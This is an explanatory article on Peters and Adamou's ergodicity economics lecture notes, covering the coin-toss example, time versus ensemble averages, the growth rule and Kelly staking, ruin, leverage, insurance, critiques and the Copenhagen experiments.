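# Peters and Adamou's lecture notes on ergodicity economics

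## What are the lecture notes, and what does their opening coin toss show?

Ergodicity economics is a line of research on how people make decisions under risk and how they should. It distinguishes two ways to average a quantity such as a person's wealth. The first is over all the outcomes chance could produce at a given moment, and the second is along a single history over a long time. Since the seventeenth century, economic theories of choice have mostly used the first. Ole Peters and Alexander Adamou, who have done much to develop the field, argue that a person who faces risk repeatedly lives through only one history, and so should look at how wealth grows along it. They make this argument in *Ergodicity Economics*, a set of lecture notes they wrote at the London Mathematical Laboratory, a research institute, and posted free online.

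### The authors, the notes and the textbook

Peters received his doctorate in theoretical physics from Imperial College London in 2004. Around 2006, he began to apply ideas from statistical mechanics to economic decisions, according to the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity research where he is an external professor. Statistical mechanics is the physics of how large numbers of randomly moving particles produce predictable overall behaviour. Econ Journal Watch, which publishes comment on academic economics, lists him as the Laboratory's founder. Adamou, an applied mathematician who also has a doctorate from Imperial, was a resident fellow at the Laboratory from 2012 to 2022 and has since moved to the shipping-data business.

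Peters and Adamou expanded the notes in public, alongside a blog that the London Mathematical Laboratory announced as a companion to a "growing set of lecture notes". The oldest posts on the programme's website, Ergodicity Economics, date from February 2017. The July 2017 version of the notes has four chapters. The first uses a coin toss to introduce the definitions and continuous-time mathematics that the rest of the text needs. The second, on decision theory, derives a rule for choosing between gambles from long-run growth. The third, on populations, covers many people whose wealth fluctuates at once, and the fourth applies the same reasoning to financial markets.

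Scribd, a document-sharing site, hosts a repost of this 2017 text, but later versions may differ because Peters and Adamou kept revising their own copy on the programme's website. Ecosyste.ms' *Ergodicity Economics lecture notes*, an index entry for a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub, reproduces a change log of 28 November 2019. By then the notes were divided into parts, with background mathematics in Part I, "Tools", and Peters and Adamou had updated everything up to chapter 5 since June 2018. Citations vary too, and *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems* (2024) lists the notes under the year 2018. A chapter number from one version may therefore refer to different material in another.

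The material later became a book, Peters and Adamou's *An Introduction to Ergodicity Economics* (2025), which LML Press, the Laboratory's imprint, published in June 2025. The 204-page text is intended for a one-semester course at upper-undergraduate level or above. It opens with the same coin toss and has at least ten chapters, compared with four in the 2017 notes. It develops at length the idea of behaviour that maximises the long-run growth of wealth, then applies it to insurance, cooperation, inequality and markets. According to the London Mathematical Laboratory's (2026) programme for a March 2026 meeting, chapters 5 to 7 deal with individuals, chapters 8 and 10 with inequality and markets, and chapter 9 with cooperation.

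Peters and Adamou may no longer post the notes. In June 2026 the programme's home page linked to the textbook, events and an archive, but not to the notes, which may be somewhere in the archive. They now direct newcomers to the textbook, which they cite as the introductory text in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018; revised September 2026).

### The coin toss

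Peters invented the game for a fifteen-minute talk to a lay audience in London in 2011. Someone tosses a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the player's current wealth and tails takes away 40%. The player cannot hold anything back, so each round multiplies all of the player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. Should the player accept, knowing the game will go on for many rounds?

One way to answer is to imagine a very large crowd of players who each start with $100 and toss their own coin. After one round, half have $150 and half have $60, for an average of $105. The average grows by 5% in every later round too, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 whatever the players hold. After t rounds it is 100 × 1.05^t dollars, which grows without limit, so by this measure the game looks attractive.

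In *The infamous coin toss*, Peters follows a single player. If the player starts with $100, heads raises it to $150, and tails then takes away 40% of that, leaving $90. Tails first gives $60, and heads then brings it to $90 again. A head and a tail together therefore multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 in either order. Over a long run of tosses, the proportion of heads approaches one half, so wealth changes by a factor of 0.9 every two rounds, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 every round, a loss of about 5%. With probability one, the player's wealth approaches zero.

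Both calculations are correct, and a direct count for a fixed number of rounds helps show how they fit together. Suppose a player starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds. Final wealth depends only on the number of heads, k, and equals 100 × 1.5^k × 0.6^(100−k) dollars. The expected value is 100 × 1.05^100, or about $13,150. The median player, with 50 heads, finishes with about $0.52. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, since 55 heads leave only about $50, and the chance of 56 or more is about 14%.

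| Heads in 100 tosses | Final wealth | Chance of at least this many heads | Share of the expected value from these histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.52 | 54% | over 99.9% |
| 56 | $126 | 14% | over 99.9% |
| 60 | $4,915 | 2.8% | 99.5% |
| 65 | about $480,000 | 0.18% | 94% |
| 72 | about $293 million | 0.0006% | 50% |

The last row explains the puzzle, because half of the $13,150 comes from histories with 72 heads or more, which only about one player in 159,000 has. Swapping one tail for a head multiplies final wealth by 2.5, so a history with 72 heads leaves the player more than 500 million times richer than one with 50, though it is only some 20,000 times less likely. Losses cannot offset these gains, because a player who started with $100 can lose no more than $100. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024), which uses the same game, likewise explains that almost all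 players end up with negligible wealth, and a few exponentially growing fortunes dominate the average.

This average is hard to observe. In a computer simulation of 1,000 players over 100 rounds, the chance that any of them throws 72 heads is below 1%, so the simulated average will nearly always be far below $13,150. Adding players helps for a while, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If the number of players stays fixed, their average eventually decays too.

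The expected gain of 5% is the right figure for an investor who holds an equal share in an enormous number of independent games and collects the proceeds at the end. Peters and Adamou object that an individual player has no access to all those games. Their own conclusion is about the limit in which the number of rounds goes to infinity, so someone who will play only once or twice learns little from it. After 10 rounds the median player has $59, but the chance of being ahead is still 38%. It drops to 14% after 100 rounds and to roughly one in 7,000 after 1,000.

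The conflict disappears if heads adds a fixed $50 and tails subtracts a fixed $40, regardless of the player's wealth, and the player can go into debt. Average wealth in the crowd then rises by $5 a round, and each player's wealth rises at the same average rate over a long enough time. Peters and Adamou call the dynamics additive when each round adds or subtracts an amount that does not depend on current wealth, and multiplicative when each round multiplies current wealth by a random factor. The difference between the crowd's average and the individual's long-run result comes from the multiplication. Peters regards multiplicative change as the usual case for anything that reproduces itself, such as rabbits, viruses or the money in a trading account.

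### Expected value, time average and ergodicity

The notes give these ideas exact names. The expected value of a quantity, which physicists know as the ensemble average, is its average over all possible outcomes at one moment, weighted by their probabilities. If x_i(t) is the wealth of player i after t rounds, the expected value is the limit of

[x_1(t) + x_2(t) + … + x_N(t)] / N

as the number of players N goes to infinity while t stays fixed. The time average uses a single player and lets the number of rounds T go to infinity:

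[x(1) + x(2) + … + x(T)] / T.

In the notes, a quantity is ergodic if its expected value is constant and equals its time average with probability one. In other settings, mathematicians use the word more strictly, for a system that eventually explores all the states open to it. Peters and Adamou say they use it only to mean that the two averages are equal. In this sense the word describes a quantity rather than a whole process, since the same coin toss can have some quantities that are ergodic and others that are not. The London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics*, a short introduction for the general reader, nevertheless refers to ergodic processes.

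Wealth is not ergodic in this game. Its expected value rises by 5% a round, but its time average is zero, because a single player's wealth shrinks towards zero and the early rounds count for less and less in a long average. (The familiar loss of 5% a round is the rate at which one player's wealth shrinks, not the time average of wealth, though popular accounts tend to confuse the two.) Changes in wealth, measured in dollars, are not ergodic either. The expected change is 5% of the player's current wealth, so no single figure describes the changes for both rich and poor players.

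Taking logarithms cures this, since a logarithm turns multiplication into addition. Heads adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 to the logarithm of wealth, and tails subtracts about 0.511. These two numbers are the same in the first round as in the thousandth, and the same for a pauper as for a millionaire. The expected change is therefore constant:

½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053.

Each round is an independent draw from the same two numbers, so by the law of large numbers the average change along one history also converges to −0.053, with probability one. Changes in the logarithm of wealth are therefore ergodic, although the logarithm itself is not, because it drifts downwards. Converting −0.053 back gives e^(−0.053) ≈ 0.949, which is again the one player's long-run factor.

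The same analysis applies to the additive game, but without a logarithm. Wealth drifts upwards and so is not ergodic, but its changes in dollars are, with an average of $5 both across players and over time. By this definition, even the balance of a risk-free savings account that grows at a fixed rate is non-ergodic, so the term does not imply danger. The coin toss ought to worry the player because its two growth rates have opposite signs. The ergodicity test is useful because it identifies the quantity whose expected value shows what will happen to a single player over time. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou extend the search for such a quantity well beyond these two games.

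### Geometric Brownian motion and the precursors

The first chapter then moves from coin tosses in separate rounds to wealth that fluctuates continuously. The model is geometric Brownian motion, the standard baseline for stock prices in the theory of finance:

dx = x(μ dt + σ dW).

Here x is current wealth and dx is its change over a very short time dt. The drift μ (mu) is the expected proportional growth per unit of time. The volatility σ (sigma) sets the size of the random fluctuations. These come from dW, an independent draw at each instant from a bell curve with mean zero and variance dt. Because x multiplies the whole bracket, gains and losses are proportional to wealth, as in the coin toss.

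The solution is

x(t) = x(0) exp[(μ − σ²/2)t + σW(t)],

where W(t) is the sum of all the shocks up to time t. That sum typically grows only as fast as the square root of t, so when one divides it by t it vanishes in the long run. The wealth of a single player therefore grows at the rate μ − σ²/2 with probability one. Expected wealth grows at the rate μ, because in the average over all histories the few with very favourable shocks make up exactly the missing σ²/2. With a drift of 5% a year and a volatility of 20%, expected wealth grows at 5% and one history at 3%. Raise the volatility to 40% and the single history shrinks at 3% a year, while expected wealth grows just as before. The coin toss corresponds to a drift of about 4.9% a round and a volatility of about 45%.

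The term σ²/2 comes from simple arithmetic, an observation the notes credit to the mathematician William Allen Whitworth. He showed in 1870 that a fair bet becomes a losing one when the gambler repeats it multiplicatively. A gambler who gains 10% and then loses 10% has 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original money left, a loss of about 0.5% a round, which is half the square of 10%.

Two later precursors also appear in the notes. Kiyosi Itô's 1944 paper on the stochastic integral supplied the rules for handling equations that contain a term like dW, and the σ²/2 follows from these rules. In 1956, John Kelly worked out what share of their wealth gamblers should stake to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run. The coin toss is therefore not original mathematics, as critics have pointed out, and Peters acknowledges this in *Ergodicity economics*, a history of the field. He writes that Kelly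 never used the word "ergodicity" but reasoned in the same way, and that others would sooner or later have made Peters's own discoveries.

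## How do the notes choose between gambles, and how do they treat ruin?

In the second chapter of the 2017 notes, Peters and Adamou rank gambles by their time-average growth rate, the rate at which one person's wealth grows in the long run with probability one. Under this growth rule, a person chooses the gamble with the highest rate.

Peters and Adamou adopt the rule as an axiom and do not try to prove that people ought to follow it. They also treat endless repetition as a thought experiment. Imagining that someone tosses the same coin forever removes luck and leaves a single number for each gamble.

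### The five steps

The notes turn the rule into a procedure:

1. Specify the gambles on offer, with each possible payout in dollars, its probability and the time the gamble takes. Declining to play counts as a gamble that pays nothing.
2. Specify the wealth dynamics, meaning how wealth would change if the person took the gamble again and again.
3. Find the stationarity transformation, the increasing function of wealth whose changes have the same distribution in every round.
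4. Compute the time-average growth rate of each gamble, which is the expected change in the transformed wealth divided by the time the gamble takes.
5. Choose the gamble with the highest rate.

Step 2 matters most, because a list of payouts and probabilities does not determine the dynamics. Suppose a player with $100 can win $50 or lose $40 on a fair coin toss. Under additive dynamics, the stationarity transformation is wealth itself and the growth rate is $5 a round. Declining gives zero growth, so the player accepts. Under multiplicative dynamics, the transformation is the logarithm and the growth rate is about −5% a round, so the player refuses.

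The first toss is identical in both cases, so someone who will face it only once cannot decide from the gamble alone which kind of repetition to imagine. In the 2026 revision of *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou base the choice on the person's circumstances. Additive dynamics may suit a worker with a wage and no savings, while multiplicative dynamics are more realistic for someone with a lot of invested capital.

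Step 3 is easy for these two games, but other dynamics need a calculation. Suppose wealth follows dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dW, where a(x) is the drift in dollars at wealth x and b(x) is the size of the fluctuations. For a smooth function v(x) with first and second derivatives v′ and v″, Itô's rules give

dv = [a(x)v′(x) + ½b(x)²v″(x)] dt + b(x)v′(x) dW.

The changes in v have the same distribution at every level of wealth only if the expression in square brackets and the factor in front of dW are both constant. In geometric Brownian motion b(x) = σx, so v′ has to be proportional to 1/x, which makes v the logarithm. The expression in brackets then equals μ − σ²/2, the growth rate of a single history. One function has to meet both conditions, so some processes have no stationarity transformation. Peters and Adamou derive which processes have one. They now call v the "ergodicity transformation".

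Their revision also states the aim more exactly. A person should choose the process that, after a long enough time, will have produced more wealth than any alternative, with a probability as close to one as desired. Dollars gained per year can't be used to compare processes that grow exponentially, because that figure goes to infinity for all of them. But v increases with wealth, so whichever process is ahead in v is also ahead in dollars, and the change in v per year can approach a finite number. Peters and Adamou require that this long-run number exists and that it equals the expected value. A process that can end in bankruptcy may fail the second requirement.

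### How much to stake

So far the player has had to stake everything or nothing. Peters notes that letting the player hold some wealth back leads to Kelly's rule for the best stake, known as the Kelly criterion. If the player stakes a fraction f on the same coin in each round, heads multiplies total wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f. The growth rate is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f),

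and it is highest at f = 0.25. A head and a tail then multiply wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, a gain of about 0.6% a round. After 100 rounds the median player who started with $100 has about $186, where staking everything would have left 52 cents. At a stake of one half, a head and a tail cancel exactly (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and any larger stake shrinks wealth in the long run. Expected wealth, by contrast, keeps rising with the stake all the way to 100%.

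### Decay, total loss and bankruptcy

Ruin can mean several things. In the coin toss, wealth decays towards zero but never reaches it. The median player's $100 is worth less than a cent after about 175 rounds, which most people would call ruin. Yet the growth rate is still finite, at −5% a round, and the player could recover with enough heads.

Losing everything in a single round is different. If a gamble multiplies wealth by a factor G with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes all of it, the growth rate under multiplicative dynamics is

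(1 − p) ln G + p ln 0.

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the whole sum is minus infinity for any p above zero, however large G is. Someone who repeats the gamble forever will eventually hit the fatal outcome, and no later gain can help because any multiple of zero is zero. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads pays double or nothing. Staking everything raises expected wealth by 20% a round, but the first tail leaves the bettor with nothing. *The Kelly Criterion*, an introduction hosted by Stanford University, explains that betting everything each time gives a growth rate of minus infinity almost surely, unless the coin always lands heads. Under the growth rule, the best stake is 20% of wealth, which gives growth of about 2% a round.

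This is the closest the growth rule comes to a ban on risking ruin, and it resembles an argument popularized by the essayist Nassim Taleb. But the ban is crude, because the rule gives a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything the same score as a one-in-two chance and so cannot rank them. The score also doesn't reflect how long the disaster is likely to take. With a risk of one in a million per round, a player has an even chance of surviving about 693,000 rounds.

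A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism* quotes an example from critics of the programme. One process reduces $10,000 to half a cent over three rounds. The other offers a 99.9% chance of $10 million and otherwise nothing. Under multiplicative dynamics, the growth rule ranks the first process higher, because losing more than 99% a round is still a finite growth rate, while any chance of ending with nothing makes the expected growth rate negative infinity.

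The result also depends on the loss being total. If the one-in-a-million disaster left the player with one cent out of $100, it would lower the growth rate by only about 0.001 percentage points a round, and a modest prize would make up for it. So what counts as wealth matters a great deal. Someone who loses all their savings but can still earn a wage has not reached zero if future earnings count.

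Under additive dynamics, losing everything is a subtraction like any other, so the growth rate stays finite. The 2017 notes mention that a player could go bankrupt in the additive game but do not build this into the model. Suppose the player, who wins $50 or loses $40 each round, must stop once their wealth reaches zero or less. By direct calculation, a player who starts with $100 has about a 57% chance of eventually going bankrupt, while one who starts with $1,000 has about a 0.6% chance. The growth rate is $5 a round for both, so it does not reflect this difference in risk.

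The mathematics behind the rule also fails when a player can go bankrupt. Some histories stop growing for good and others continue at $5 a round, so no single growth rate holds with probability one. For the player with $100, the expected long-run rate is about $2.15 a round, but no history grows at that rate. Peters describes the same problem in Francis Galton and Henry Watson's 1875 model of extinction, where a family line may die out or continue forever and expected values average over both outcomes.

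Researchers in the programme treat ruin as a subject for further work. The London Mathematical Laboratory's *EE2023 program* (2022) includes a talk by James Price of the University of Warwick on extending ergodicity economics to "Ruin and Finite-time problems". On the Laboratory's website, Peters and his colleagues list absorbing states, which a process can enter but never leave, among their current research topics. Calculating the probability of going broke by a certain date requires this kind of analysis in addition to the growth rule.

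### Leverage and market efficiency

The notes apply the same reasoning to an investor who can borrow. Leverage is the value of the investor's risky holdings divided by the investor's own wealth. At a leverage of 2, someone with $100 borrows another $100 and puts $200 into shares. If the riskless interest rate is r, the risky asset's expected return above that rate is m, and its volatility is σ, then leverage ℓ gives long-run growth of

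g(ℓ) = r + ℓm − ℓ²σ²/2.

The expected gain rises in proportion to leverage, but the penalty for fluctuations rises with the square of leverage. Growth is therefore highest at a leverage of ℓ = m/σ², where m is the excess return and σ is the volatility. The notes use a riskless return of 5% a year, an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, which put the optimum at 0.05/0.0324, or about 1.54.

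| Leverage | Growth of expected wealth, % a year | Long-run growth of one history, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| 1.54 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 25.0 | −0.9 |

Above a leverage of about 3.1, the investor would do better to hold only the riskless asset, and above about 3.9, wealth shrinks in the long run. An investor maximising expected wealth would still borrow without limit. The long-run growth rate is fairly flat near its peak, so a small error in leverage reduces growth only slightly, but the location of the peak depends on an excess return that investors can only estimate.

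Wealth cannot hit zero in this model because prices move without jumps and the investor adjusts the holdings continuously. In a real portfolio, a sudden 65% fall in the risky asset would wipe out an investor with a leverage of 1.54, and a 26% fall would wipe out one with a leverage of 3.9.

Peters and Adamou also use this formula to build a theory of market efficiency. If the best leverage for the whole market stayed well above 1, anyone could beat the market by borrowing to buy more of it, so they expect prices and volatility to adjust until the best leverage is close to 1. With a volatility of 18%, a best leverage of 1 would mean an excess return of about 3.2% a year.

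### Insurance

Peters recalls that the economist Kenneth Arrow suggested he use insurance to present the programme's ideas. If the buyer and seller agree on the odds, one gains in expected dollars what the other loses, so no fee can raise the expected wealth of both. Expected wealth therefore doesn't explain why they would both sign a contract.

The notes use a shipping example. A shipowner with $100,000 sends cargo on a month-long voyage that earns $4,000 if the ship arrives. The ship has a 5% chance of sinking, and replacing it would cost $30,000. An insurer with $1,000,000 offers to cover the ship and the lost profit, $34,000 in all, for $1,800. The expected payout is $1,700, so the contract lowers the owner's expected wealth by $100 and raises the insurer's by the same amount.

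Growth rates lead to a different answer. Without insurance, the owner's wealth grows at

0.95 ln 1.04 + 0.05 ln 0.70 ≈ 1.943% a month.

With insurance the owner is certain to gain $2,200, a growth rate of ln 1.022 ≈ 2.176% a month, which is about 0.23 percentage points higher than without it. (The 2017 text prints 0.24, which is the difference if both rates are first rounded to two decimals.) The insurer's growth rate also rises, from zero to about 0.007% a month. Any fee between roughly $1,728 and $2,038 benefits both sides. Both can benefit because $34,000 is about a third of the owner's wealth but only 3.4% of the insurer's, and under multiplicative dynamics a loss does more harm the larger it is relative to wealth. Under additive dynamics the range of fees shrinks to a single point, $1,700, where neither side gains.

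Total loss is also a problem when pricing insurance. In *Insurance as an ergodicity problem*, Peters and Ben J. consider a person with wealth x and no other income who may lose L with probability p. They derive x[1 − (1 − L/x)^p] as the highest fee worth paying for insurance. If L is the whole of x, so is the fee, even when p is tiny. They accept this and say that such a person is "in a sense well advised" to pay. But the fee takes all of the person's wealth only when the loss is exactly 100%. With a 5% chance of losing 95% of one's wealth, the highest fee is about 14% of wealth. With the same chance of a loss that leaves a millionth of one's wealth, it is about half.

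Peters tested the argument in a simulation published in *Annals of Actuarial Science* in 2023. Five agents repeatedly faced a 5% chance of losing 95% of their wealth. Each offered the others cover at the lowest fee that would not reduce its own growth, and bought cover when doing so raised its growth. Five other agents maximised expected wealth and so never bought insurance. The insured agents became exponentially richer than the rest. The result supports insurance over no insurance, but the comparison group considered only expected wealth, while standard economic theory also allows for risk-averse people, who would have bought cover too. The simulation also left out the possibility of going broke, since an agent always kept 5% of its wealth after a loss.

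### Pooling and taxation

Two people can also reduce fluctuations without a contract over a particular loss, by putting their wealth together after each round and splitting it equally. Suppose n people each have wealth that follows geometric Brownian motion with the same drift μ and volatility σ, and their shocks are independent. The average of n independent shocks has a variance of σ²/n, because good and bad luck partly cancel. The penalty for fluctuations falls in the same proportion, and everyone's wealth grows at

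μ − σ²/(2n).

With a drift of 5% and a volatility of 40%, a person alone loses 3% a year in the long run. Two people who pool their wealth gain 1%, and the growth rate of a very large group approaches 5%. In the coin toss, one player loses about 5% a round, two who pool lose 0.2%, and three gain 1.6%. Expected wealth grows at the same rate with or without pooling, so someone who looks only at expected wealth has no reason to share. In any given round the luckier player gives money away, and benefits only if the arrangement lasts. The gains also depend on the players' risks being independent, since pooling doesn't protect against a shock that hits everyone at once.

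The notes treat taxation as partial pooling, in which everyone pays the same fraction of their wealth into a common fund and receives an equal share of it. Peters explains that when the rate of this reallocation is positive, wealth shares keep returning towards the average, but when it is negative, money flows from poor to rich and the gap between them keeps widening.

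## Do the objections and the experiments support the programme?

Under multiplicative dynamics, the growth rule ranks gambles exactly as expected utility theory does for a person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth. Both use the expected change in ln x, which the growth rule also divides by the time the gamble takes. But expected utility theory lets the utility function differ from person to person. Economists often choose it from the isoelastic family,

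u(x) = x^(1−η)/(1−η),

where η (eta) measures aversion to risk. At η = 0 only expected wealth matters. At η = 1 the logarithm replaces the formula, and a higher η means more caution.

*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares the two approaches for an investor who can borrow. The growth rule recommends a leverage of m/σ², where m is the risky asset's excess return and σ is its volatility. Expected utility theory recommends m/(ησ²), where η is the investor's relative risk aversion. With the notes' figures of 5% and 18%, the growth rule gives 1.54, as does expected utility theory when η = 1. When η = 2, expected utility theory gives 0.77. The more cautious investor gives up about one percentage point of long-run growth a year for half the volatility, which is a mistake under the growth rule but a matter of taste under expected utility theory.

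Peters and his co-authors regard this freedom as a weakness. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and Gell-Mann complain that utility functions are so general that they predict little. Under the growth rule, the logarithm follows from the dynamics, whereas in expected utility theory it is an assumption. Peters and Adamou also cite a 2017 review by four economists, who found that estimates of people's utility functions change with the context and predict new choices poorly.

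Peters and Adamou have since shown that the two theories agree whenever the utility function matches the ergodicity transformation of the dynamics (the notes' stationarity transformation). They also prove that, conversely, almost any smooth utility function is growth-optimal under some dynamics. This weakens their complaint, because someone who picks the dynamics after seeing a person's choices can make nearly any preference look growth-optimal. The growth rule makes a prediction only if the dynamics are known in advance, as they are in an experiment.

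### Does expected utility theory assume ergodicity?

In a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, Peters wrote that economic theory makes an "indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity". Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that economic theory makes no such assumption. Expected utility theory can describe a single choice by one person, so it needs no averages over time or over many people. Expected utility is a score for ranking options, and nobody has to receive it as a payoff.

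Peters answered in the same journal with *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020). In their 2026 revision, Peters and Adamou sum up their case in the slogan "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". Someone with linear utility accepts the notes' opening coin toss, but their actual utility then shrinks by about 5% a round.

This argument succeeds against the version of the theory that Peters and Adamou specify, in which utility is a quantity that a person has more or less of as time passes. It fails against the version most economists defend, in which the utility function only summarises a person's choices. In that version, someone with linear utility knowingly accepts a near-certain loss for a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, which is a strange preference but doesn't involve an error about averages.

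In *The Peters Paradox*, a blog post from May 2020, the economist Roger Farmer notes that a person with logarithmic utility already refuses to stake everything on the coin toss. He attributes the gap between the two growth rates to Jensen's inequality, by which the expected logarithm of a random quantity is never more than the logarithm of its expected value. For the coin toss, these are −0.053 and 0.049. Jensen's inequality explains why one rate is lower, but it takes the law of large numbers, the step the notes emphasise, to explain why a single player's wealth follows the lower rate.

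### Samuelson's argument about the long run

Someone who follows the growth rule will, with a probability that approaches one, end up richer than someone who follows a different strategy. In a 1974 paper that Toda quotes, the economists Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson denied that everyone with a long enough horizon should therefore follow the rule. They criticised writers who hoped that the law of large numbers would let them replace every utility function with the logarithm.

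A small calculation shows why it doesn't. Suppose a player stakes the Kelly criterion's 25% of wealth on each toss of Peters's coin, so that heads multiplies wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9. If the player has η = 2, utility is −1/x, and each round multiplies the expected value of 1/x by

½(1/1.125 + 1/0.9) = 1.

Expected utility therefore never changes. After 1,000 rounds the player has about a 96% chance of being ahead, but is still indifferent between playing and staying out. As the rounds go by, losses become less likely but the worst ones become larger, and for this player the two effects cancel exactly. The player would rather stake about 12.5%, whether there are ten rounds left or ten thousand. The solution to Toda's investment problem does not depend on the horizon either.

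Peters and Adamou defend the growth rule with an evolutionary argument that people who follow it will accumulate more than others and eventually dominate. This may predict who ends up with most of the wealth, but it doesn't show that a more cautious person is making a mistake. Toda accepts, however, that objections of Samuelson's kind won't persuade anyone who rejects expected utility theory. Samuelson's argument doesn't contradict the notes, which adopt the growth rule as an axiom, but it does contradict the stronger claim that a long horizon makes the rule right for everyone.

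A short horizon causes a different problem. Doctor and colleagues, the critics whose three-round example came up in the discussion of ruin, give a version without total loss in their supplement. A person starts with $10,000 and chooses between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides the money by 1,000 in each round. Process B multiplies it by 10, except that with a probability of one in 10,000 it divides it by 10^200,000. Almost anyone would still choose B for three rounds, but the growth rule favours A because B typically does worse over many rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, B typically gains about 10,000 factors of ten and loses 200,000 in a single disaster, while A loses only 30,000.

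The ranking is correct if the rounds continue forever, but absurd if there are only three. Expected logarithmic utility gives the same ranking, so the example counts equally against an economist who insists on the logarithm. Most economists don't insist on it, and can give this person a utility function that limits how bad a loss can be.

### Is the programme new, and how much does it cover?

Farmer and Toda both object that growth-optimal investing is old. Farmer credits Kelly's 1956 paper with the solution to the repeated coin toss, and Toda traces the investment rule to the economist Henry Latané in 1959. They are right, but the notes acknowledge Kelly and earlier precursors. Peters and his colleagues describe the field as a collection of insights that many researchers had separately, and they are trying to combine these into one theory.

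The economist John Quiggin was more sympathetic. In 1982 he proposed rank-dependent utility, a theory in which people can give extra weight to unlikely extreme outcomes. In *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, he saw a possible connection between the two theories, since a person who keeps taking small risks of disaster will very probably suffer one eventually. He added that he had not yet followed all the details of Peters's argument.

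A more serious objection is that people want things other than growth. Toda describes an investor who earns an income through youth, middle age and retirement, and must decide in each period how much to spend and how much to invest. Economists have standard methods for this problem, and Toda doubts that the growth rule can solve it. Taken literally, the rule would require the investor to spend as little as possible. Doctor and colleagues point out that people try to avoid sharp drops in income and spend more while raising children. They also cite thousands of studies of differences between people, including one of risk preferences with 2,939 subjects in 30 countries. Peters and Adamou's general theorem covers more kinds of dynamics than the 2017 notes, but wealth is still the only goal.

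Toda's title comes from his charge that the programme has produced few testable implications. Yet he says researchers could test the investment rule against real portfolios. Peters and Adamou name another test. If someone's wealth dynamics change, the utility function that best fits their choices should change too.

A dispute in Econ Journal Watch was partly about whether such tests can separate the theories. Ford and Kay argue in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) that the programme is traditional growth optimisation with a new "metaphysical justification", and that no general theory of risky choice can leave out psychology. Eleven researchers, including Peters and Adamou, responded in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (Hulme, Vanhoyweghen et al., 2023). They say that Ford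 and Kay wrongly think the growth rule applies only where no measurable uncertainty is left, and that the two theories made different predictions in recent experiments. Ford and Kay maintain in *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024) that their criticism "remains unanswered".

In the dispute over uncertainty, consider an investment with a volatility of 20% a year. The standard deviation of its average growth rate over 100 years is only 2 percentage points, and it keeps shrinking over longer periods. But wealth becomes less predictable with time. After 100 years, an investor whose luck is one standard deviation above average has about seven times the median wealth. That spread matters to anyone who cares about final wealth, though someone who cares only about the growth rate can ignore it.

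### The Copenhagen experiments

The first experiment to vary the dynamics of wealth took place in a brain scanner in Copenhagen in 2017. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, analysed data from 18 people who took part on two days, starting each with 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155). On one day, each of nine abstract images added or subtracted a fixed sum. On the other, each of nine new images multiplied wealth by a fixed factor, from about a half to about two. Participants first learned the effects by watching their wealth change. They then made 312 choices a day between two pairs of images, where each pair represented a fair coin toss between its two effects. Participants did not see the outcomes. At the end of the day, the experimenters applied ten of them, chosen at random, and paid out up to 2,000 kroner.

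The growth rule predicts η = 0 on the additive day and η = 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, and η rose for every participant, by 1.00 on average. Meder and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The Bayes factor for a change in η was 29 million. The Bayes factors favouring the growth rule were about 81 against a fixed isoelastic function and about 77 against a version of prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of risky choice.

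A simpler measure gives weaker support. Linear and logarithmic utility favoured different gambles in 25 of the 312 choices. In those choices, participants picked the logarithmic option 72% of the time on the multiplicative day, as predicted. On the additive day they were predicted to prefer the linear option, but they picked the logarithmic one 49% of the time. So the evidence that behaviour changed between the days is stronger than the evidence that it matched linear utility on the additive day.

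Doctor and colleagues criticised a preliminary version of this study. They thought that multiplicative outcomes are harder to work out, and that people may have been more cautious simply because they were less sure of the odds. They also objected that the prospect theory model left out probability weighting, the tendency to treat a 50% chance as if it were higher or lower.

*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment designed to address some of the criticisms. The researchers registered the design and analysis before collecting data. They recruited 68 people in Copenhagen and analysed 58, after excluding two who were ineligible and eight who had not learned the images well enough. Each person did an additive and a multiplicative session in random order, with 135 learning trials and 160 choices in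 each. Wealth started at 1,000 points, was always shown on the screen and changed immediately after every choice. The final payment was proportional to it. Participants received 500 kroner and could earn up to 5,000 more, though the average was about 500.

The group estimate of η was 0.10 in the additive session (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) and 1.06 in the multiplicative session (0.66 to 1.46). All 58 individual estimates were higher in the multiplicative session. Skjold and colleagues compared the growth rule with a model in which each person has the same η in both sessions, and found a Bayes factor of about 4 × 10^121.

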